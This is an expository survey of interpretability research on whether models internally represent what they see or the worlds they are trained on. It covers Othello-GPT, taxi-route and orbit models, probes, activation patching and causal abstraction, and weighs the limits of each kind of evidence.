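Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared open models' answers with what they could read directly from the same models' vision encoders, on tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two pictures. The models' answers were far less accurate than the direct readings, and often little better than chance. They tested three explanations. They could still read the visual information in later layers, so it had not degraded on its way through the network. Better prompts helped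 only a little. Retraining the language model improved results more than retraining the vision encoder or the connection between the two, which suggests that the language model is the bottleneck.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used probes on more than 6,000 images to estimate how often a model's errors come from failing to use visual evidence it had encoded. They attribute 84 percent of errors to this failure in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both open models. Allowing for mistakes by the probes, they put the lower limits at 77.5 and 61 percent.

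In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models leave such visual information unused because they tend to turn what they see into words and then compare the words. In one test, a model had to find which of four shapes matched a marked one. The researchers also chose a match directly from the model's activations, by picking the shape whose activations were most similar to those of the marked shape. With familiar shapes such as stars and circles, the smallest Qwen3-VL model got 97 percent right when it reasoned in writing, and the direct method got 100 percent. With random squiggles that have no name, the model got 29 percent right at best, barely above chance, while the direct method got 74 percent.

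The direct reading had some advantages. The researchers supplied each shape's location and reported the result from the best layer, while the model had to find the shapes, compare them and choose a letter. But those advantages were the same for stars and squiggles, so they can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger for squiggles.

Changing the models gave stronger evidence. The models' answers improved when Shahgir and colleagues taught them arbitrary names for the squiggles. Training them on the matching task worked even better, although their activations then linked the shapes less clearly to distinct words. The models had apparently learned to compare the shapes directly, so the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of their design. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in several model families without retraining, by masking parts of the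 image to highlight the regions that the model's deeper layers attended to.

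## Do models trained only on moves or routes track the board or the map?

Vision-language models receive the pictures they describe, but other models receive only a record of what happened, such as the moves of a board game but not the board. A transformer can use the whole record at every step, so its outputs alone can't show whether it has computed the position along the way. To find out, researchers have trained small networks on records from simple worlds whose true state they can always calculate.

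### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over to show that player's colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, and a single move can change several of those colours.

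Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. The researchers didn't give it the rules or any information about which squares were next to each other. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the second's 5.17 percent, compared with 93 percent before training.

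The game has far too many possible sequences to memorise, but the researchers still tested for memorisation. Black has four possible opening moves, so they picked one and removed every training game that began with it. A model trained on the remaining games chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time in games it had never encountered.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong for the model trained on random games and 9.4 percent for the championship model. An extra layer lets a probe do some of the calculation itself, so the researchers also tried these probes on an untrained network. There the probes got about 25 percent wrong, so their low error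 rates on the trained models depended on what those models had learned.

Even an accurate probe might detect information that the model doesn't use, like the decoy device's camera signal. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on that altered board. They had to repeat the change in later layers because those layers otherwise restored some of the old position. Across 1,000 cases, the choices contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in legal play, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model could not have memorised replies to those boards, because no training game had reached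 them.

So the activations carry information about the board, and that information affects the predicted moves. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this, but warns against relying too heavily on the phrase "world model", which the AI researcher Andrew Ng used when he cited the Othello work in a discussion of whether language models understand the world. The evidence covers only one game and one use of the information. The "world" is also unusual because the list of moves determines every position, whether or not anyone sets up a board, so strictly speaking Othello-GPT tracks what its input implies about a board.

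### "Mine" and "yours"

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. A black disc counts as "mine" when Black is to move and as "yours" when White is. The same pattern of activations therefore stands for black at one move and white at the next, so no linear probe for "black" can work consistently throughout the game. When the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 75 percent for black and white.

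This code suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a model that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of the rule. The code also makes interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc over by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about as few as the earlier method. They also erased discs, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

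Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board in its early layers and the legal moves afterwards, and it mostly did until about the middle of the game. Later, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board did, even when the researchers counted only the squares that made those moves legal. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simple rules about which squares are empty and what surrounds them may be enough to predict the moves. Yet changing the model's internal board in the second half of the game changed the predicted moves appropriately, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99. The researchers suggest that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, only some of which use the full board.

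### Other models and hidden states

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. It would have stayed below 0.2 percent if the second move had been as easy as the first.

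Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the models had learned similar things by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measuring how closely the results matched. The similarity ranged from 69 to 97 percent, which they regard as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time. Two models can also have similar activations without representing the board, for instance if both track which squares are filled. The models' success at choosing legal moves is a firmer replication than the comparison of their activations.

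In Othello the moves determine the board exactly, but in many situations the evidence leaves the true state uncertain. Suppose a box contains either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90 percent of the time, with equal probability. After every toss, someone swaps the coin for the other kind with probability 10 percent. An ideal observer who sees only the tosses starts at 50 percent for the biased coin. After one head, the probability that the biased coin will be in the box for the next toss is 61 percent, and after two heads it is 69 percent. If the first toss is a tail, it falls to 23 percent. In general, the observer updates the probability b(i) of each hidden state i by the rule

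b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) P(x, k | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that state i produces the observation x and is followed by state j.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained only on the outputs of processes with hidden states come to represent the probabilities an observer would assign to those states. (The residual stream is the running set of activations that each layer adds to.) With three hidden states, an observer's beliefs at any moment correspond to a point in a triangle, and in one of the processes the points for all possible histories form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the model's final activations that closely matched this fractal, so the activations carried the probability of each state, not just a best guess about which one was present. But finding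 a projection is a form of probing, so the model's predictions may not depend on those probabilities.

### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

An ideal observer treats two histories alike if they lead to the same beliefs about the present. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a behavioural test, which doesn't require access to a model's activations. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them as lists of directions, such as "north" and "east". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the models received only the start, the destination and the directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

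The usual test is whether a model's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can score well on this test without keeping any record of the board. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are seldom full. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal much later, so the researchers followed the Myhill–Nerode theorem and compared whole sequences of later moves.

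Suppose two avenues run north to a river, with a cross street at every block, and a taxi starts on the west avenue three blocks from the river.

| Directions so far | Where the taxi is | Can it go north twice? | Can it go north three times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, east | East avenue, two blocks from the river | Yes | No |
| East, north | East avenue, two blocks from the river | Yes | No |
| East | East avenue, three blocks from the river | Yes | Yes |

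The first two routes lead to the same corner, so a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 percent. The *compression* measure tests whether the continuations match. In the real test, the two routes also have the same destination, since that affects which way to go. The third route leads to a different corner, so the model should allow "north, north, north" after it but not after the others. The *distinction* measure tests whether the model separates routes in this way. Its recall is the share of the real differences in possible continuations that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are correct.

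| Training routes | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But the models often treated two routes that led to the same place differently.

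For the detours, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1 percent of turns cut the shortest-route model's valid routes from 99 to 69 percent. Its training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, and a 1 percent chance at each turn would disturb about a third of routes that long. A similar share failed, which suggests the model seldom recovered from even one detour.

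Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. When a route used a street that doesn't exist, they added a street to the map, choosing the one that best fit the rest of the route. The random-walk model's map had streets that started in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. For comparison, the researchers randomly changed some directions in routes from the true map, matching the model's error rate, and drew a map from those routes. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

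The drawing alone doesn't show that the model has an impossible map, because the procedure assumes that the model has one fixed map and attributes every error to a false street. A model that had the right streets but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position would also appear to have an impossible map. The same random-walk model handled detours best, completing 74 percent of its routes validly even when the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns.

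### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Some of the same researchers ran a different kind of test a year later. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

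F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who already understood orbits in terms of forces should need few examples to do this. After further training on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers next trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples. They found a different formula for each sample, and three of the five didn't include distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

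In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so nothing in the input showed which bins were close together. The transformer learned which were close only roughly, and it could hardly have calculated forces without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

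What their networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and size of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but recovered the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true. This makes sense, because the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²,

where the r's are now positions, Δt is the time between them and aₜ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network limited to two positions can't predict well without calculating something like the last term. A network with 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The networks with more positions also predicted more accurately.

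A model that fails a test for Newton's law may therefore still have a good model of orbits in other terms. But Liu and colleagues studied a simpler set of orbits and used probes without interventions.

### Why the two kinds of evidence seem to disagree

Training data explains much of the contrast between Othello-GPT, which looks like a success for internal methods, and the taxi models, which look like a behavioural failure. Random games and random walks cover far more of the possible situations than expert games and shortest routes do. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues applied their taxi measures to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression and 100 percent on distinction recall, while the version trained on championship games scored 0 and 27 percent. When a tenth of the moves were replaced at random, the first version still produced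 valid games 97 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. Earlier probes had also made more than five times as many errors when reading the board from the championship model.

Probes and behavioural measures can also test different things. The taxi probe recovers where the taxi is now, whereas the compression measure depends on which streets lead on from there. A model may do much better on one than the other. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in general-purpose language models answering questions about small simulated rooms. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4 percent of questions about what was directly in front of it, 5.9 percent of those that required remembering earlier observations, and 25.3 percent of those about what an action would cause.

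Compression is also a demanding measure. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route, and counted the pair as a failure if the model ruled out any of them after the other. If inconsistencies were independent and equally common for every pair, a model that was inconsistent on only 2.3 percent of continuations would pass half the time, because 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. A score of 10 percent would correspond to inconsistency on 7.4 percent of continuations. These errors are real, but they may be less widespread than a low score suggests. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100 percent.

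Another weakness of the distinction measure is that it treats a street as missing from a model's map if the model gives the turn onto it a probability below 1 percent. A model trained on shortest routes should give probabilities that low to legal turns in the wrong direction. Strong Othello players likewise avoid many legal moves. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the best route onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

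Finally, a model may track only as much of the world as its task requires. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to report the whole board. Mamba, one type of network, often reported a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They also cite earlier work that found Othello-GPT's calculations to be more like a "bag of heuristics", or a set of rules of thumb, than a coherent model. That finding is compatible with the successful interventions, because whether a move is legal depends on only a few lines of discs. A large set of local rules, each using a few squares of the internal board, would respond correctly when someone changed one square.

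### Can failure show that a world model is missing?

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that behavioural failure alone doesn't show that a model lacks a robust world model. Anyone who makes that claim must either examine the model internally or explain why their tests should have drawn out everything it could do. In the simulated rooms of *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.4-mini gave false answers 15 percent of the time when it received a room as a list of objects and 29 percent when it received the room as a plan drawn in text characters. Someone who tested it only with the plan would have underestimated what it could do.

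But examining the model internally doesn't easily settle the matter. Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white pieces failed on a model that did represent the board, but in other terms. A failed probe may mean that the information is absent or that the researchers chose the wrong categories, just as a failed behavioural test may mean that they asked in the wrong way.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use the Othello labels to warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. They argue that probes are too coarse to identify states such as beliefs without behavioural tests in many contexts. For example, they distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A belief should stay the same when the stakes change, but an acceptance may not, so investigators need to vary the stakes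 and observe what the system does. The same reasoning applies to a map. If a model stops using its map whenever it meets a detour, a probe that works on ordinary routes won't reveal this.

If a model fails repeatedly across a fair range of situations, that is good evidence that it doesn't use an accurate map in those situations, but weaker evidence that it contains no such map. Further training can help reveal information hidden in the model, but it can also teach the model something new, so researchers need to give an untrained copy the same training and compare the two.

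In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues compared a transformer that had already learned Othello from 20 million games with one that started from scratch. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to every board position and trained both to predict the labels from small sets of games. A network that used the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer was also worse at giving different answers for different positions, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. It didn't use whatever it had learned about the board in the new task.

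## How far can evidence from inside a model be trusted?

Researchers studying a model's internals may want to show that its activations carry certain information, that changing those activations changes the output, or that the model follows a particular algorithm. These claims need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict its refusals from one layer's activations, they have shown that the layer carries that information, but not that it causes the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried. They still don't know whether they have found the mechanism of refusal, or whether the same change would work on a new kind of prompt.

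### When a probe finds more than the answer shows

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe itself. With enough adjustable numbers, it can memorise which label goes with which input. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a *control task*. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train a second probe of the same design to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which one goes with each word. If it is almost as accurate as the first probe, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

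Even a probe that passes this check may detect information that the model doesn't use, like the camera signal in the decoy device, or information that anyone could find without looking inside the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested for the second possibility. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50 percent. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, even for argument structures absent from the probe's training data. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so guessing would give 0.5.

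Most of this information was also available without a probe. The model chooses its answer by comparing a score for YES with a score for NO, and the difference between them is its margin:

m = score(YES) − score(NO).

The model answers YES whenever the margin, m, is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so it always answered YES. But the margins were usually higher for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by margin alone gave a score of 0.89. When the researchers raised the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other argument structures, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well, but this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

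| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct with adjusted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Ranking score of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Ranking score of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model gave fewer correct answers than the middle one mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore in the output probabilities, which count as behaviour if a tester can see them.

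Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, so many of the altered conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves. When valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the score was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. That difference is better evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

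The probe added more on a navigation task, in which the model had to determine whether a series of moves ended at a given point. For paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin scored 0.59. For longer paths, neither did much better than guessing.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most studies of hidden knowledge work. For the model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, scored 0.95 at predicting which conclusions were correct, compared with 0.82 for a probe. Most of the models' errors were fragments, which are easy to see in the text. A researcher who tried only the probe might have concluded that the model had hidden knowledge of its errors.

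None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't alter any activations, so their results don't show whether the information the probe found affected the margin.

### Activation patching step by step

Researchers usually test for such an effect with activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the method with two sentence openings, "The manager", which takes "is", and "The managers", which takes "are". Suppose we want to know whether a particular attention head affects the choice of verb.

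1. We run the model on "The managers" and save the head's activation.
2. We run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". Suppose this preference is −3, which means that it favours "is".
3. We run it on "The manager" again, but replace the head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. We compare the results. If the preference rises to −1, the head's *indirect effect* is 2.

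If the unaltered model's preference after "The managers" is +3, the patch has moved the preference a third of the way there, so this head alone doesn't account for the choice. The two inputs should differ only in the feature we are testing. If we had taken the activation from "The dogs", we couldn't tell whether the change came from the plural or from the switch to animals.

Patching can work in either direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *noising*, which puts an altered value into the original run, from *denoising*, which puts an original value into the altered run. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the original answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results, depending on how components work together.

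| How two components produce the answer | Noising one of them | Denoising one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer stays the same | Original answer returns |
| Both are needed | Answer changes | Original answer doesn't return |

Someone who used only noising would miss both components in the first case, and someone who used only denoising would miss both in the second. Mueller therefore recommends combining the two. Searching for combinations of components instead soon takes a lot of computation, because even the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

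### When another component takes over

A component may also stay inactive until another one fails. Mueller cites earlier findings of such backups among the attention heads of language models. Suppose a main head adds 4 points to the score for the correct word while a backup head adds nothing. If we remove the main head, the backup adds 3 points, so the score falls by only 1. We might then conclude that the main head hardly mattered, although it supplied all 4 points in the normal run. If we hold the backup's output at its normal value while removing the main head, the score falls by 4. Likewise, in the censor example from the philosophy of perception, an experimenter has to keep the censor idle while changing the signal.

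Mueller writes that removing components one at a time would reveal the main component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, removing the main component doesn't change the output, so removing them one at a time reveals neither. In either case, removing the backup alone has no effect because it was doing nothing.

Active components can also hide one another's effects. Suppose two neurons both raise the activity of a third, and either alone can bring it close to its maximum. Removing one has little effect, even though removing both would have a large one. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown this kind of redundancy in large language models. The effects of components in those models usually add together, so removing one component makes a measurable difference.

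Researchers can miss another kind of cause if they keep only the components that affect the final output. A component can affect a later one that matters to the output without making much difference to the output itself. Similarly, suppose a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. The boulder made her duck, and ducking saved her, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

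Mueller found causes that an earlier analysis had missed in Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. The earlier analysis had identified an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed no earlier features influencing it. Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the final prediction, and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences. Keeping every such local cause would make the analysis unmanageably large, so researchers have to decide how much detail they need.

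### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can also produce an effect by putting the model into a state it never enters in normal use. For example, some researchers remove a component by replacing its activation with the average over many inputs. If two neurons' joint activity always falls on a circle, the average is the circle's centre, which no real input produces. If the output then changes, the cause may be the loss of the neurons' information or the abnormal value.

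Patching with saved activations avoids that problem, but researchers often patch a combination of activations instead of a whole component, because networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can activate pathways that are normally dormant. Suppose a lamp detector has three wires. Wires a and b are both 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, but b has no effect on the report. Wire c would affect the report, but it is always 0. The detector reports a + 2c, where 1 means "on".

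| Situation | a | b | c | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp off, average of b and c patched | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Lamp off, b and c both copied exactly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of wires b and c is 0 with the lamp off and ½ with it on, so it carries information about the lamp. If an engineer raises the average to ½ while keeping the difference between the wires at 0, both wires go to ½ and the report changes to "on". The engineer could wrongly conclude that the average controls the report. In normal use, b never affects the report and c never changes. If the engineer instead copies the exact values of both wires from the lamp-on run, the report stays "off", which reveals the mistake.

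Defenders of the method reply that its explanations are still useful because they let people predict and control the model, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but the engineer could control the report through the average and still be wrong about what causes the report when nobody is interfering.

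### Several algorithms in one network

To identify an algorithm, researchers have to say which steps the model goes through and where in the network each one happens. Some first look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that can reproduce the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its parts. Others start with a candidate algorithm, look for internal states that correspond to its steps, and test the match by patching, which means swapping a state between two runs. For example, they might swap the state they think represents whether the first pair of objects match. If such swaps always affect the output as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, at least for that step. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right.

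Méloux and colleagues asked whether meeting these standards guarantees a unique explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer 1 if it finds either. These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

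The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, making 45,543 in all. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways of matching them to the network's activations with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

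One neuron can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of them are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count an activation of 1 or 2 as true, but "A and B" if we count only 2 as true.

As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, which suggests that the simplicity of the task is part of the problem. "Exclusive or" has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little random noise that the researchers added, so there is little on which explanations can differ. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few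 layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Finding different circuits doesn't always mean that a model uses different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence the model had already encountered, with common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between common and rare words also worked.

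As a check, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules depending on a cue. Their method correctly found that those circuits worked differently, so it can detect a real difference. They didn't look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

The same study shows that a test can easily overstate a circuit's accuracy. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the ones they claim are important. Doing this raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

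### Can any network match any algorithm?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a more general result. Under a few assumptions, if researchers may use any mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that can produce it. The possible inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit.

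A sufficiently complicated mapping can work like a lookup table. It can label each pattern of activations with whatever value the algorithm would have, and turn each swap into a pattern that produces the output the algorithm would give. The resulting match between the network and the algorithm is due to the mapping's flexibility and doesn't show how the network works. Probes have the same weakness when they are powerful enough to do the calculation themselves.

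The researchers also tested networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem didn't cover. In one task, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango, and must complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to Pythia models whose settings were still random. With a linear mapping, they came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and the match improved during training roughly as the model's performance did.

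Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects carry out all sorts of computations if computation is defined loosely enough. They see the theorem as partly good news, because each mapping also provides a way to control the network through the algorithm's steps. For a single, precisely defined task, they are inclined to say that this is enough for the network to count as carrying out the algorithm. But people usually want an explanation to cover new cases too, and for that they need to restrict which mappings are allowed.

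One restriction is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and his co-workers had earlier trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. They couldn't match single neurons, or groups of them, to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they found the steps by rotating the activations. Allowing only linear mappings can exclude real mechanisms, though, because some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that no linear mapping captures. A negative result may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong thing, as with the linear probes that failed to find black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

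Another reply is to test the explanation on a different kind of data. If a network has a general state for "these two match", an explanation developed with shapes and faces should also work for arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that internal steps found with linear mappings help to predict how models handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. New examples of the same kind are not enough to expose the problem, because when Sutter and colleagues measured their scores on examples they hadn't used to fit the mapping, random networks still matched perfectly.

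An overall score can also hide where an explanation works. An algorithm that correctly predicts the results of 80 percent of swaps may be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs by whether their internal states are interchangeable in the way the algorithm predicts. Researchers can then use the failures to improve the algorithm.

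### Behaviour first or mechanism first?

Friedman and Duede argue that findings from inside a model need to be anchored in its behaviour across a wide range of settings. They draw on a 2017 argument by John Krakauer and other neuroscientists that studying a brain's components isn't enough to explain what the brain does. Weakly electric fish, for instance, sense their surroundings with electric fields and adjust them when another fish's field interferes. Scientists studied this response in detail by applying signals to the fish's whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that signals this broad mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that reach a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

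Researchers can make similar oversights with language models. One probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing negations, so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. A probe might also detect whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true, which would usually give the same results. To check for this, researchers need statements that are true but widely doubted, or false but widely believed. Friedman and Duede call for "severe" tests of this kind, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

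They suggest varying a model's training and instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. The earlier conversation can matter a good deal. In a 2025 experiment they describe, models gave their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, their stated opinions and choices both shifted. A probe tested only at the start of conversations could miss such a change.

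Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for starting with the mechanism, though they wrote before Friedman and Duede and don't reply to them. They compare a model that we know only by its outputs to an oracle. We can trust it because it has been right before, but the content of its prediction gives us no reason to. They also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's as well. Explaining the camera device as a timer would give the right outputs on ordinary evenings, but it would be wrong about every step between the lamp and the report.

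This is a good reason to require more than matching outputs. But the tiny network that computed "exclusive or" had thousands of explanations whose intermediate steps matched its activations, so matching activations doesn't single out one mechanism either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that whether an explanation is good depends on how much precision people need and which concepts they use. They also accept that explaining a model may not explain a larger system that includes tools or other models.

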